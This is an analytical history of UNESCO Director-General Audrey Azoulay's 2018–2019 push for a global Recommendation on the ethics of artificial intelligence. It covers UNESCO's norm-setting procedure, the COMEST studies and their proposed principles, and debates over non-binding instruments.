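# Audrey Azoulay's early case for a global ethics of artificial intelligence at UNESCO, 2018–2019

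## UNESCO and the ethics of AI when Azoulay took office

Audrey Azoulay is a French politician and civil servant who became Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, in November 2017. During 2018 she made the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) one of the agency's priorities. She argued that no international ethical framework covered the technology as a whole, and that UNESCO was the right body to write one. In November 2019 the agency's Member States gave her a mandate to draft a text, and two years later they adopted it as the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

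Azoulay came to the post from cultural administration, and little in her career had concerned computing. She studied at Sciences Po in Paris, at Lancaster University and at the École nationale d'administration, which then trained much of France's senior civil service. She worked on financing public broadcasting and on state aid to the film industry. As culture minister from February 2016 to May 2017, she took up the protection of endangered heritage, particularly in the Middle East.

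UNESCO was short of money when Azoulay took over, partly because the United States, which announced in October 2017 that it would leave, had paid no dues since 2011. Her predecessor, the Bulgarian politician Irina Bokova, had described the effects to the agency's governing board in *Address by Irina Bokova, Director-General of UNESCO* (2016). Cuts had reached 37 per cent in central services, 30 per cent in support functions and 16 per cent in programmes. One person did all the technical development of the website. Bokova warned that a spending plan of $507 million might leave about $1 million for all of UNESCO's cultural work in the field worldwide. She thought the agency could recover from a loss of capital, but called the departure of talented staff, which had already begun, a fatal threat.

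A poorer UNESCO could still write international norms, and some members valued this above its other work. The Swedish National Commission for UNESCO (2019), which links Sweden to the agency, saw UNESCO's potential in its normative work. A text that governments negotiate in Paris probably costs less than a programme in the field, but it still costs money. Bokova complained in the same speech that statutory business now took up the culture sector's entire regular budget.

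### How UNESCO makes norms

UNESCO's constitution and rules of procedure, both printed in its *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), divide the work among three bodies. The General Conference, in which every Member State has one vote, meets every two years, sets policy and appoints the Director-General on the Executive Board's recommendation. The Executive Board, made up of 58 Member States elected by the Conference, prepares the Conference's agenda. The Director-General heads the Secretariat, which is UNESCO's staff. A Director-General can therefore hold meetings on a subject, commission studies and propose a new text, but only the General Conference can order the drafting of a convention or a Recommendation, and only it can adopt one.

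UNESCO sets norms for states through three kinds of text, called standard-setting instruments. One is the convention, a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and binds only the states that ratify it.

A Recommendation needs a simple majority and is not legally binding. It sets out principles and norms that the Conference invites states to apply through legislation or other steps their constitutions require. Each government must still submit the text to its competent national authorities within a year and later report to UNESCO on what it has done. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments*, a guide to the agency's education texts, describes states as politically and morally obliged to carry out Recommendations although they are non-binding. States face no sanction if they fail to do so, so the obligation's force depends largely on whether governments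 are reluctant to report inaction.

A Declaration is a statement of principles. States do not ratify it, and these rules do not require them to report on it. Its timetable is also more flexible, because the General Conference decided in 1978 that a proposal for any instrument other than a convention or a Recommendation could set its own deadlines.

For conventions and Recommendations the order of steps is fixed, and it runs across two sessions of the General Conference. A proposal cannot reach the agenda without a preliminary study of its technical and legal aspects. The Board examines that study and may ask experts for a fuller one. The Conference then decides whether the subject needs international regulation at all, how far regulation can go, and whether a convention or a Recommendation is the right form. If it says yes, the Director-General starts drafting. The 1996 edition of the manual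 gives these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Executive Board examines the proposal and the preliminary study | 90 days before the first session |
| The Director-General sends Member States the study and the Board's observations | 70 days before the first session |
| The General Conference decides whether to regulate, and in what form | At the first session |
| Member States receive the Director-General's preliminary report, sometimes with a first draft | 14 months before the second session |
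| Member States send in their comments | 10 months before the second session |
| Member States receive the final report with a draft text | 7 months before the second session |
| A committee of government experts meets, if the Conference has asked for one | 4 months before the second session |
| That committee sends Member States the draft it has approved | 70 days before the second session |
| The General Conference debates, amends and votes | At the second session |

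The 2017 session of the General Conference closed on 14 November, the day before Azoulay took office. The Conference could not consider a proposal on AI until its next session, in 2019, or vote on a finished Recommendation until 2021. In special circumstances, it can suspend most of its rules by a two-thirds majority. Unless it did so, any Director-General who wanted a Recommendation on AI had to persuade governments twice, two years apart, in a field that was changing quickly.

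### The record in bioethics and the ethics of science

In an interview for *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an issue of UNESCO's quarterly magazine, The UNESCO Courier, Azoulay cited as the agency's credentials more than twenty years of work on international instruments in bioethics and the ethics of science and technology. A note to the interview listed five of these instruments.

The oldest of UNESCO's three bioethics declarations is the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights of 1997. It describes the genome as the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense", gives each person the right to decide whether to learn the results of a genetic test, and rejects the reproductive cloning of human beings as contrary to human dignity. The International Declaration on Human Genetic Data of 2003 covers the collection, processing, use and storage of such data, with consent as the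 central condition. The Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights of 2005 covers medicine and the life sciences more generally and includes principles on privacy, discrimination and the sharing of benefits from research.

Of the three, the 2003 text is the closest to the later debate on AI. Genetic data allow an insurer or an employer to draw conclusions about a person who may not know what the data reveal, and much of the worry about machine learning in 2018 was similar. The similarity is limited because medical research already had ethics committees and a long practice of asking for consent, while software companies had no equally established safeguards.

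The other two texts on the list, both from 2017, are the Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change and the Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers, which is the only Recommendation among the five. UNESCO had used only Declarations in bioethics. Its members had therefore shown that they could agree on principles for a new science, but there was less evidence that they would accept regular reporting on how they applied them.

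Two UNESCO expert bodies do the preparatory work for texts like these. The International Bioethics Committee drafted the three bioethics declarations. The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), which UNESCO set up in 1998, is made up of independent experts. British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics* describes the commission's task as formulating ethical principles that give decision-makers criteria beyond purely economic ones. COMEST can advise but has no power over states, though its work can lead to a formal instrument. At a June 2017 meeting of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, a speaker presenting the commission's forthcoming report on robots said that the climate declaration, then awaiting adoption, was based on "work we have done" over the previous two years.

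### What COMEST had already written about robots

The robotics report was UNESCO's most substantial work on AI before Azoulay arrived. The idea came from Pugwash, the international movement of scientists against weapons of mass destruction, whose president sits on COMEST by right. The commission formed a working group in September 2015, circulated a draft in June 2017 and adopted the final text on 14 September 2017, two months before Azoulay took office. Like other COMEST reports, it does not bind Member States.

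COMEST (2017) based its analysis on a distinction between deterministic and cognitive robots. A deterministic robot follows its program, however complicated, so its makers can in principle foresee what it will do. A cognitive robot uses AI to learn from experience and adjusts its own algorithms, so people can predict its behaviour only statistically. For deterministic robots, COMEST assigned responsibility to the manufacturer and thought that ordinary legal means, such as standards and national or international law, would be enough. For cognitive robots, it divided responsibility among the designer, manufacturer, seller and user, and wanted codes of practice and the precautionary principle in addition to law. It also wanted a person to be able to take control where a machine might kill or seriously injure someone.

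COMEST conceded that its scheme, by making everyone in the chain responsible, might leave nobody really responsible. It offered two partial remedies. Developers could try harder to anticipate the effects of a design, or society could treat each new kind of robot as an experiment and introduce it on a small scale, under observation, before it spread. Neither remedy settles who is liable when something goes wrong, and the commission admitted that engineers and policymakers would find its framework difficult to put into practice.

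The report names seven values and principles: human dignity, autonomy, privacy, avoiding harm, responsibility, beneficence and justice. COMEST meant them to guide rules at every level, from engineers' codes of conduct to international conventions. The report's recommendations include ethics teaching for people who design robots, public debate, and retraining for workers whom robots displace. The report also raises the possibility that industrial robots might open a new divide between developed and developing countries, a concern that Azoulay later voiced about AI in general. According to British Pugwash, COMEST called for a complete ban on developing and using autonomous weapons. The Courier's summary a year later mentioned only "warnings against" them.

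Some of the commission's questions were more speculative. A notice from the UNESCO Chair in Bioethics in Barcelona quotes a preliminary draft in which the working group did not rule out that future robots might have sentience and emotions, and therefore moral status. In the summary of the adopted report, this possibility appears as a question.

By September 2017, UNESCO's own advisers had written about learning machines, unpredictable decisions, human control and global inequality, but under the heading of robots. They counted mobility among the main features of a modern robot, whereas programs that rank job applicants or choose what news people read do not move. To address AI itself, COMEST would have to start from software and data. It took a first step in that direction in late 2017, when it began to examine the Internet of Things.

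### AI under Bokova, and the other initiatives of 2017 and 2018

Bokova left little on record about AI. Her account of UNESCO's programmes in the October 2016 speech ranges from girls' education to radio spots against the Zika virus but does not mention AI. The closest item is a working group on the gender digital divide. In a World Economic Forum article, *How do we skill our kids for tomorrow's green economy?*, Bokova (2017) listed "coming to grips with the fourth industrial revolution" among the world's challenges. The phrase refers to a wave of new technologies that includes AI, but her subject was education for sustainable growth. More was happening below the level of the Director-General. The International Bioethics Committee adopted a report on big data and health in 2017. On 21 December that year, five weeks into Azoulay's term, UNESCO staff ran a session on big data and AI at the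 Internet Governance Forum in Geneva. The session emphasised privacy and data protection, according to GCED Clearinghouse's *UNESCO advocates for a human rights-based approach on big data*. Azoulay added the political weight of her office and, in time, the aim of a text that governments would adopt.

Many other organisations were already writing principles for AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the 23 Asilomar principles after a conference of AI researchers in January 2017. The next month the European Parliament recommended legislation to the European Commission in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The Université de Montréal opened consultations on its Montreal Declaration in November 2017, and the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, had issued two drafts of its guidance on ethical design by the end of that year. Amnesty International and Access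 Now, a digital rights group, launched the Toronto Declaration on discrimination in machine learning in May 2018. The French government based its national AI strategy on a report that Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, delivered in March 2018. The European Commission appointed a high-level expert group that June, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, convened its own experts to prepare principles for governments. UNESCO joined the OECD group as a member and the Commission's as an observer, according to the Secretariat's paper in UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo relativo a la ética* (2019). The call for a worldwide framework also had precedents. *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), a statement completed in March 2018 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which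 advises the Commission, urged work towards a "common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework" for AI. The group drew its own proposed principles from the European Union's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

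## Azoulay's argument for a universal ethical framework

### How the aim hardened

On 11 June 2018 Azoulay opened a seminar on AI held by the Brazilian and Turkish delegations to UNESCO at the agency's Paris headquarters. She called AI a new border for humanity to cross, and said UNESCO needed to work on its ethics because the technology directly affected education, culture and science. Her initiative at that point was "to open a discussion" on the subject, and the electronic musician Jean-Michel Jarre, a UNESCO goodwill ambassador, offered to support it, according to the South Asia Foundation's *Mme. France Marquet, SAF Representative to UNESCO, attended Reflection on artificial intelligence* (2018).

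Seventeen days later, in *Address by Audrey Azoulay, Director-General of UNESCO*, a speech on the Korean island of Jeju, Azoulay (2018) said that UNESCO would try to define an ethical framework "that could lead to the adoption of ethical principles". AI took up a few paragraphs of a speech mostly about education, climate change and heritage. Still, she had the adoption of principles in mind almost from the beginning, and over the next nine months she spoke of it more firmly.

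In her July interview with the UNESCO Courier, Azoulay said the agency should lead a worldwide ethical debate and "make it possible, if Member States so wish," to establish a common foundation of principles. The condition reflected the limits of her office. The magazine's editorial quotes the same sentence without the five words about Member States and does not mark the omission. The words are also missing from the editorial in the French edition, Le Courrier de l'UNESCO (2018). The editors called an international regulatory instrument "essential" and described it as a task that UNESCO was "in the process of undertaking", although the General Conference had not ordered one. They may only have wanted a shorter quotation, but people who read only the editorial would have thought the project was further along than it was.

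On 18 July Azoulay told reporters in Beijing that the world had not yet had a conversation about AI. Business Standard's *Unesco Director General seeks global debate on AI* (2018) quotes her as saying that a discussion of its ethics "cannot happen without China". She announced a conference in Paris for January 2019. In August she asked COMEST for a study. In December a UNESCO forum on AI in Africa drew more than 200 people, according to Africanews (2018).

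Her fullest statement of the case is her article of 21 December 2018 in the UN Chronicle, a United Nations magazine. In it she placed the African forum in Marrakech, whereas UNESCO's press release of March 2019, translated in UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance*, puts it in Benguerir. *UNESCO Forum in Morocco to Examine Artificial Intelligence Challenges* (Bazza, 2018) describes Benguerir as a smaller town near Marrakech, which probably explains the difference. She wrote cautiously that the dialogue "could eventually lead, with the agreement of Member States," to key ethical principles, which is no firmer than what she had said in Jeju.

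The tone changed at the Paris conference, which UNESCO and the Japanese government finally held on 4 March 2019. Azoulay told the audience that "the time is more than ripe to define the ethical principles" for AI, according to the press release reprinted in IT Edge News as *UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence urges human-centred governance of AI*. COMEST's working group had finished its study six days earlier and recommended a standard-setting instrument, so she now had expert support for her position. In a talk on 7 May, *(Re)Construire la confiance dans les technologies*, Azoulay (2019) specified that the instrument would be a Recommendation and gave 2021 as the date.

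### The argument and its terms

Azoulay never set out her case as a formal argument, but the interview, the article and the March speech together give one:

1. AI affects every field in which UNESCO works.
2. The questions it raises are ethical rather than technical.
3. Separate, uncoordinated initiatives let people pick the ethics that suit them.
4. UNESCO is the natural forum for a worldwide debate.
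5. States should therefore agree on common principles there.

In the United Nations article, Azoulay described a "humanist" approach as developing AI on the basis of values and human rights. In March she added that AI should serve "collective choices". Human rights and collective choices are usually compatible, but they can conflict. For example, a majority may well want facial recognition in every station. Azoulay did not say which should prevail in such a case, although her frequent appeals to fundamental rights suggest that she would have put rights first.

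Azoulay used "universal" in several senses. UNESCO is universal because every member has a voice, and the principles would be universal because they would apply everywhere and to all kinds of AI. She also wanted the benefits to reach everyone, and insisted that Africa should help develop the technology "upstream" as well as use it. A text can be universal in one sense but not in another, which matters for the dispute over the United States and the comparison with the OECD's principles.

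### The risks she named

Most of the dangers Azoulay listed came from systems already in use in 2018. As an example of bias, she said that algorithms trained on ordinary language had picked up its stereotypes. She mentioned data confidentiality and targeted advertising as privacy concerns, and asked who is responsible if an accident occurs after a machine has made the decision. She also worried about manipulation, asking whether people keep their freedom of action "when our desires are anticipated and guided". Unequal access probably concerned her most, since she returned to it in nearly every statement. For instance, educational software that adapts to each pupil was too expensive for most of the world, so it could widen the gap between rich and poor.

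She said much less about people losing control of advanced systems. In the interview she asked how far a machine's autonomy and decision-making power should go, but did not answer the question. In the December article she distinguished the immediate effects of AI from its "long-term ramifications", which she did not describe. She also wrote that the guiding principle of AI "is not to become autonomous or replace human intelligence", which reads as a wish, since many researchers were trying to achieve one or the other. In her May 2019 talk, Azoulay mentioned the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could destroy the world. She responded that people had to deal with the ethical questions that existing systems raised before even considering strong, self-aware AI.

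The glossary in the UNESCO Courier issue calls artificial general intelligence, a machine able to solve any kind of problem, "pure fiction, for now". Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, wrote in the issue that machines pose no existential threat because they have no will of their own and remain tied to the objectives people give them. Tee Wee Ang and Dafna Feinholz, who worked on bioethics and the ethics of science at UNESCO, were more cautious, setting general AI aside because experts did not agree on whether it was feasible.

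The glossary's dismissal depends partly on its definition of general AI, which requires consciousness and feelings. A very capable system without either could still escape its operators' control by pursuing a badly chosen objective too effectively, and Ganascia's point about assigned objectives does not address that possibility. In Azoulay's defence, she needed an agenda that almost 200 governments would recognise, and discrimination and intrusive data collection were already hurting people. But the decision to deal with present systems first left diplomats with nothing concrete to negotiate on her question about machine autonomy.

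### UNESCO's mandate and the limits of ethics

Azoulay had good evidence that AI affected UNESCO's work. Scientists in its programmes used AI to classify plankton images and count whales and seabirds, and UNESCO planned to use 3D imaging in reconstructing the old city of Mosul. Censorship algorithms, automated journalism and information monopolies affected communication, another of the agency's fields.

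This shows that UNESCO needed a policy on AI in schools, museums, laboratories and newsrooms, but not that it should write principles for AI in banking, policing or war. Azoulay named military uses and security among her concerns in Beijing, yet governments were already discussing autonomous weapons under a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The best reply is that bias and unclear responsibility arise wherever people use AI, so one general text makes more sense than a text for each sector. That seems right, but it bases UNESCO's authority on its record in the ethics of science instead of the sectors it covers, which is a narrower claim.

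Azoulay claimed that the issues "are not technological", and in the interview she asked for "not a technical debate, but an ethical one". Yet in the United Nations article she also asked, "Can values be programmed, and by whom?" Only the second half of that question is purely ethical or political. Whether programmers can make a system fair depends on their data and how they measure fairness. Whether anyone can explain a neural network's decision is largely a research problem. A ministry that demanded transparency without knowing what was achievable might get a useless document from the developer.

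Several speakers at her conference made related points. Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019) reports that Omar Bin Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, argued that discussing ethics required a better understanding of how AI is actually used. Jernej Pikalo, a Slovenian minister, said much the same about regulation. Raja Chatila, a professor of robotics, described efforts at the IEEE to build ethics into technical standards so that engineers address it during design.

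Azoulay could answer that engineers have no special right to decide which values a system serves. An engineer can tell a court how often a program wrongly labels defendants as dangerous, but cannot settle how many such errors are acceptable. She came close to this view in March, when she said that data represent choices people have made and that the debate should not be left to technical scientists. She was right in this weaker sense, which is a reason to include philosophers and the public. But it is not a reason to prefer UNESCO to a body such as the IEEE that includes them alongside engineers.

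### "Pick-and-choose" ethics and the OECD principles

Azoulay's worry about scattered initiatives was reasonable, because if every company and government can write its own principles, each can follow the list that demands least. IBM, Facebook, Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft had already formed the Partnership on AI, and new sets of principles kept appearing. In a later speech, the head of the ITU (2019) pointed to the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in May 2019 with Peking University, Tsinghua University, the company Baidu and others.

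These lists were similar, however. At the March conference Angel Gurría, the OECD's secretary-general, said his organisation was working on human-centric values, fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability. A research manager from IBM listed fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability. When the headings are nearly identical, choosing between lists matters less than deciding what "fairness" requires in a particular case. Another list would not prevent governments from picking and choosing among interpretations, especially if it was not binding.

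In July 2018 Azoulay said that no international ethical framework applied to all AI. Within a year that was no longer quite true. On 22 May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted principles for trustworthy AI in general, with recommendations to governments. In June the G20, under Japan's presidency, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Neither text is legally binding, but a UNESCO Recommendation would not be either. Some Member States later had reasonable concerns about duplication.

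The OECD and G20 texts together had the support of 48 countries, of which only one, South Africa, was in Africa. Most of UNESCO's members had taken no part in either decision, and these were the countries Azoulay most often described as at risk of exclusion. According to Digital Watch, Gurría presented the OECD principles as a way to support innovation, the adoption of AI and trust in it, whereas Azoulay gave more attention to culture, education and the gap between countries. After June 2019 it was no longer true that nobody had written a general framework, so the case for a UNESCO text rested on participation and subject matter.

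Some people still doubted that agreed principles would change anyone's conduct. A commenter on her article in Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, joked that UNESCO's past declarations would make Google, Facebook and Huawei tremble, and argued that states have interests rather than morals. But governments often find common rules to be in their interest. A small country that wants to regulate a foreign technology company is in a stronger position if it can point to principles that most other governments have accepted.

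### A universal forum without the United States

Azoulay called UNESCO "the natural home" for the debate and a forum "where everyone's voice is heard and respected". The United States left UNESCO on 31 December 2018, ten days after the article came out. When it announced the decision in 2017, it gave bias against Israel as its reason (Akers, 2025, *Trump pulls US out of ‘woke’ Unesco*). It did not return until 2023, under President Biden, so it had no vote when the General Conference took its decisions on AI in 2019 and 2021. The country where most of the largest AI companies had their headquarters was thus absent from UNESCO, though it belonged to both the OECD and the G20.

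The second Trump administration again gave notice of withdrawal from UNESCO in July 2025. LaPresse (2025) counts this as the third American departure; the first was in the 1980s. The withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025), so the United States was still a member in early December 2026. Azoulay said she deeply regretted the decision. The State Department's reasons, as quoted in South Asian Herald's *United States to Withdraw from UNESCO by End of 2026*, included an "outsized focus" on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Azoulay had presented AI as a means of reaching those goals, so by 2025 part of her framing was an obstacle in Washington.

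A defender of Azoulay's claim would rightly say that universality is about who may take part, and that one government's choice to leave does not make a worldwide body regional. American companies also have to obey the laws of the countries that stayed when they sell there, and UNESCO could work with such companies directly, as it did with Microsoft on education. But the forum's influence on leading developers is still indirect, because it depends on whether other governments turn principles into rules.

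Besides the departure, UNESCO faced divisions between Member States, which Azoulay admitted in Jeju had weakened its credibility and slowed its work. She cited recent agreements on Jerusalem and Hebron, which members had adopted without a vote, as a sign that consensus was returning. Her successor, Khaled el-Enany, still argued in September 2026 that the agency was "uniquely positioned" to moderate the AI debate, according to Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026).

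### Human rights and China

China became more important to UNESCO after the United States left. In Beijing, Azoulay praised China as a strategic partner and said she found multilateralism there, a refusal to turn inward and a willingness to share, according to Panamá América's *Unesco pide debate global sobre inteligencia artificial*. China also funded some of the discussion, and the UNESCO Courier's issue on AI carries a note thanking the People's Republic for its "generous support". The issue still raised awkward subjects. Azoulay mentioned censorship algorithms in her interview, and Ang and Feinholz asked whether a state might use personal data to control its population, though neither text named China in this connection.

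In May 2019 UNESCO and the Chinese government held a conference in Beijing that ended with the Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence and Education. Education was an easier subject for cooperation than surveillance. Surveillance was harder to leave out of a general framework, because Azoulay wanted AI to conform to "the fundamental rights that frame our democratic horizon", a phrase hard to reconcile with one-party rule.

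Agreement proved possible, at least on the wording. The Beijing AI Principles call for respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom and rights. According to ActuIA, all 193 Member States, including China, adopted the Recommendation in 2021. The preamble published by UNESCO encourages innovation that bases AI on human rights, fundamental freedoms and ethical reflection.

Governments can agree on a principle but mean different things by it. A Chinese official and a European one can both endorse privacy while disagreeing about what the police may collect. In Jeju, Azoulay had described multilateralism as a dialogue in which "compromises have to be made". On human rights, a likely compromise is strong general language that each state interprets for itself. Such language has some value because critics can quote a government's own commitments back to it, but it would not satisfy anyone who hoped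 that a universal text would narrow the differences in practice.

### Villani's warning against haste

Cédric Villani, whose report had shaped France's AI strategy, spoke at the March conference and supported its general purpose. But he thought "the goal should not be to hastily establish standards", according to Genethique's *UNESCO promotes reflection on a “humanistic approach” to artificial intelligence* (2019), which relayed an article from *Le Figaro*. He wanted people to open up the debate, compare their views and look for a basis for common values. At the conference he described AI as still experimental and said researchers needed to find out which applications would succeed.

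Other speakers that day had the opposite worry, that international instruments had always followed new technologies, when AI required governments to anticipate. Azoulay could also reply to Villani that UNESCO's procedure requires two years, which is hardly hasty for a diplomatic text, although it is a long time in machine learning. The greater danger was that negotiators would either write rules for the systems of 2019 or keep the principles so general that they gave little guidance on any system.

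Azoulay's plan partly addressed his concern. In May she promised a worldwide conversation before the text was final. But she had already said that the result should be a Recommendation, so if the General Conference agreed, the conversation would be about what the text should contain rather than whether to write one.

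## The COMEST study and the choice of a Recommendation

### The group and its central idea

When Azoulay asked COMEST for a study of AI ethics in August 2018, the commission set up an extended working group of 15 people, including three outside experts and one UNESCO official. The philosophers Peter-Paul Verbeek of the University of Twente in the Netherlands and Marie-Hélène Parizeau of Université Laval in Quebec led the group, which finished the study on 26 February 2019. The study is annexed to the Secretariat's paper in UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), with a note that the study is not exhaustive and does not necessarily represent the views of Member States.

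The group reviewed existing cases and reports, collected no new data, and described its work as an exploration. Azoulay nonetheless told the March 2019 conference that the study would give governments "major scientific support", according to IT Edge News.

The new group started from thinking, whereas COMEST's robotics report had started from machines that move. The group called AI a "cognitive technology" because it performs tasks, such as learning and judging, that only people used to do, and argued that AI therefore bears directly on education, science, culture and communication. Verbeek explained the idea in April 2019 at a UN meeting in Geneva, transcribed in WSIS Forum's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called AI "a technology of the mind" and compared it to writing, which changed how people use memory, and to the printing press, without which he thought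 there could have been no scientific revolution.

The group then asked what this meant in each of UNESCO's fields. If machines take over more jobs, schools may have to offer new kinds of courses and degrees to adults throughout their working lives. If a program predicts well but nobody can say why, scientists have to decide whether they have explained anything. Verbeek also asked what machine translation would do to small languages.

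This is a better argument for UNESCO's involvement than Azoulay's list of affected sectors. It explains why the same problem arises in classrooms and newsrooms: in both, people rely on judgements that a machine has made or shaped. But it does not show where UNESCO's competence ends. Verbeek's own examples included legal verdicts, recruitment and policing, and almost any institution that makes decisions could be added. The idea also fits some systems poorly, such as a program that balances an electricity grid, which may be dangerous if it fails but has little effect on how anyone thinks.

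### Child welfare, hiring and the human in the loop

The group's child welfare example came from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. The county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that searches public records about a family and produces a risk score. Its developers meant well and were open about their work, but the group accepted the criticism that the tool worsened existing discrimination against poor people. The tool can treat signs of poverty as signs of neglect, because a family that depends on public clinics and benefits has many records in the county's databases, while a richer family with the same problems can pay for private help and have almost none.

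That is a serious objection, but it does not settle whether the county should have used the tool, because hotline staff may also be harsher on poor families when they work without a score. Biased records alone cannot establish whether the program made decisions less fair, since that requires comparing its results with those of staff working without it.

Amazon's experimental hiring tool is a simpler case. The company trained it on about ten years of job applications, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's". Engineers could correct for that word, but they could not rule out the program using other signs of an applicant's sex, and Amazon abandoned the project. The harm was fairly easy to detect, because anyone could compare the scores of similar men and women. In child welfare it is much harder to know which decisions were right, because nobody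 learns what would have happened if staff had handled a child's case differently.

A common answer is to keep a human "in the loop", so that a person makes or approves the final decision. The group doubted that this was enough to make a machine's decision a good one. The Allegheny case supports this doubt, because people were in the loop from the start and the tool only advised the hotline staff. Someone who cannot see how a program reached its score has little basis for rejecting it. Officials are also under pressure to agree, since one who overrules a high score and turns out to be wrong will have to explain why. A person can still catch some errors, for instance by noticing something in a call that no database contains. How often this happens depends on training, time and whether managers tolerate disagreement with the machine.

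### The 12 principles and the 8 areas of concern

For a future UNESCO text, the group proposed 12 general principles:

| Principle | What the group wanted |
|---|---|
| Human rights | AI that conforms to international human rights standards |
| Inclusiveness | AI that avoids bias, allows for diversity and does not create a new digital divide |
| Flourishing | AI that improves the quality of life |
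| Autonomy | Human control at all times |
| Explainability | Systems that can give some insight into how they work |
| Transparency | Openness about the data behind a system's training |
| Awareness and literacy | Citizens who have a basic understanding of algorithms |
| Responsibility | Developers and companies that consider ethics as they build |
| Accountability | Arrangements for establishing who answers for an AI system's decisions |
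| Democracy | AI that fits democratic principles |
| Good governance | Regular government reports on AI in policing, intelligence and security |
| Sustainability | Benefits weighed against the environmental cost of the whole production cycle |

The group added eight areas of concern. Four are UNESCO's own fields: education, science, culture, and communication and information. The others are peace, Africa, gender equality and the environment. For example, the group wanted engineers to study ethics, and African countries to build AI into their development strategies while drawing on local cultures and knowledge. It also wanted developers to check for gender bias in the algorithm, the training data and the way people use the results, and it suggested using AI to study what drives conflicts.

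Several of the principles would be hard to satisfy. "Human control at all times" goes well beyond the 2017 robotics report, in which COMEST asked for human control only where a machine might do serious harm. If the phrase means that a person must approve every action, it rules out spam filters and automatic emergency brakes, which are useful because they act without waiting. Most existing systems already comply if it means only that someone can switch them off or change their instructions. A sensible rule would probably vary with the stakes and the time available, but the wording allows for neither. The group's own doubts about the human in the loop also suggest that formal control may achieve little.

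Explainability depends on who needs the explanation. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know which parts of the network produced an error, while a person refused a loan needs to know what to change before applying again. The group asked only for "insight", which is realistic for neural networks but leaves a regulator unable to say when a developer has done enough. Transparency about data is a separate demand and sometimes easier to meet, because a company can describe the records it trained a system on even if it cannot explain a particular result. But this transparency also has limits, since publishing medical or social-work records would breach the privacy of the people in them.

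The good governance principle is the most concrete of the 12 because it specifies who must act and what they must do. It is also among the least likely to attract sincere support, since governments rarely volunteer information about their intelligence services. Accountability remains as unsettled as it was in 2017 because the new group asked for arrangements but designed none.

### Why a Recommendation

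The group compared two instruments, a Declaration and a Recommendation. It thought that a Declaration might be overlooked as one more set of abstract principles among the many already in circulation. A Recommendation could also include proposals for national policy and a duty on states to report on what they had done. It could therefore set out values for governments to respect and also help them write laws and strategies.

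Part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because UNESCO can also put policy proposals in a Declaration if its members want them there. Its 2005 declaration on bioethics, for example, calls on states to take legislative and administrative measures. Calling a text a Recommendation also doesn't protect it from competition, since the OECD's principles came with advice to governments too. Neither form is binding, so the case for a Recommendation depends mainly on how well the reporting works.

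The group did not consider a convention, which would have been binding. The study's chapter on form is headed "Declaration versus Recommendation". In its covering paper, UNESCO's Secretariat listed a convention among the options but did not discuss it separately. The Secretariat called a non-binding text more flexible and better suited to the complexity of the ethical questions. It also wrote that the reports cited in the study agreed on the urgent need for a global non-binding instrument in the form of a Recommendation. This overstates the agreement, since one of those reports, the 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics, had called for a common framework that was legal as well as ethical.

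There were good reasons to avoid a treaty. Governments that disliked its terms could have declined to ratify it, and negotiators would have had to define AI precisely enough for a court, when the group itself acknowledged that there was no agreed definition. These reasons may well be decisive, but the group should have set them out in the study, which explains why a Recommendation is better than a weaker text but not why it is better than a treaty.

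### What reporting achieves

In *Evaluation of UNESCO's Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector's Conventions and Recommendations*, UNESCO's own evaluators Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders (2024) studied how states report on six conventions and three Recommendations. They interviewed UNESCO staff and outside experts and received survey answers from 110 countries. All Member States must report on the three Recommendations every four years.

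The results give little reason to expect that reports will hold governments to their commitments. Too few states replied for the evaluators to identify reliable regional or global patterns. States supplied the information themselves, often without sources, and many questions allowed only yes-or-no answers. Fewer than a quarter of the countries that answered the survey used any of the websites where UNESCO publishes the data. Yet reporting took considerable effort, with an average of 56 people contributing in each country.

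Reporting rates had, however, risen for nearly all the instruments since the previous round. Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders also found that UNESCO used the reports to plan its training and projects. In 2019, many Executive Board members hoped for something similar from an AI Recommendation when they spoke of shared knowledge and good practice. Reporting may also have an effect before UNESCO reads the reports, because a ministry must check whether it has an AI policy in order to describe it.

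The evidence comes from Recommendations on museums, historic cities and the status of artists. Governments may take more interest in AI, but they may also have more to hide. A state that uses facial recognition against its opponents can answer "yes" when asked whether it protects privacy, and UNESCO has little means of contradicting it because states report on themselves. The reporting duty therefore gives a Recommendation some advantage over a Declaration, but too little to support the group's argument.

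### The dispute over non-binding texts

Some of the people UNESCO invited to discuss AI doubted that voluntary agreements would be enough. At the March 2019 conference, Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a UN assistant secretary-general, linked the growing preference for non-binding agreements to a shift from cooperation to competition between states. "We cannot rely on everyone to be good," he said, according to IT Edge News. He expected a free market in AI to produce useful applications but also to erode privacy and increase inequality. At the Geneva session in April, Konstantinos Karachalios of the IEEE said that engineers could do their best but politicians had to regulate.

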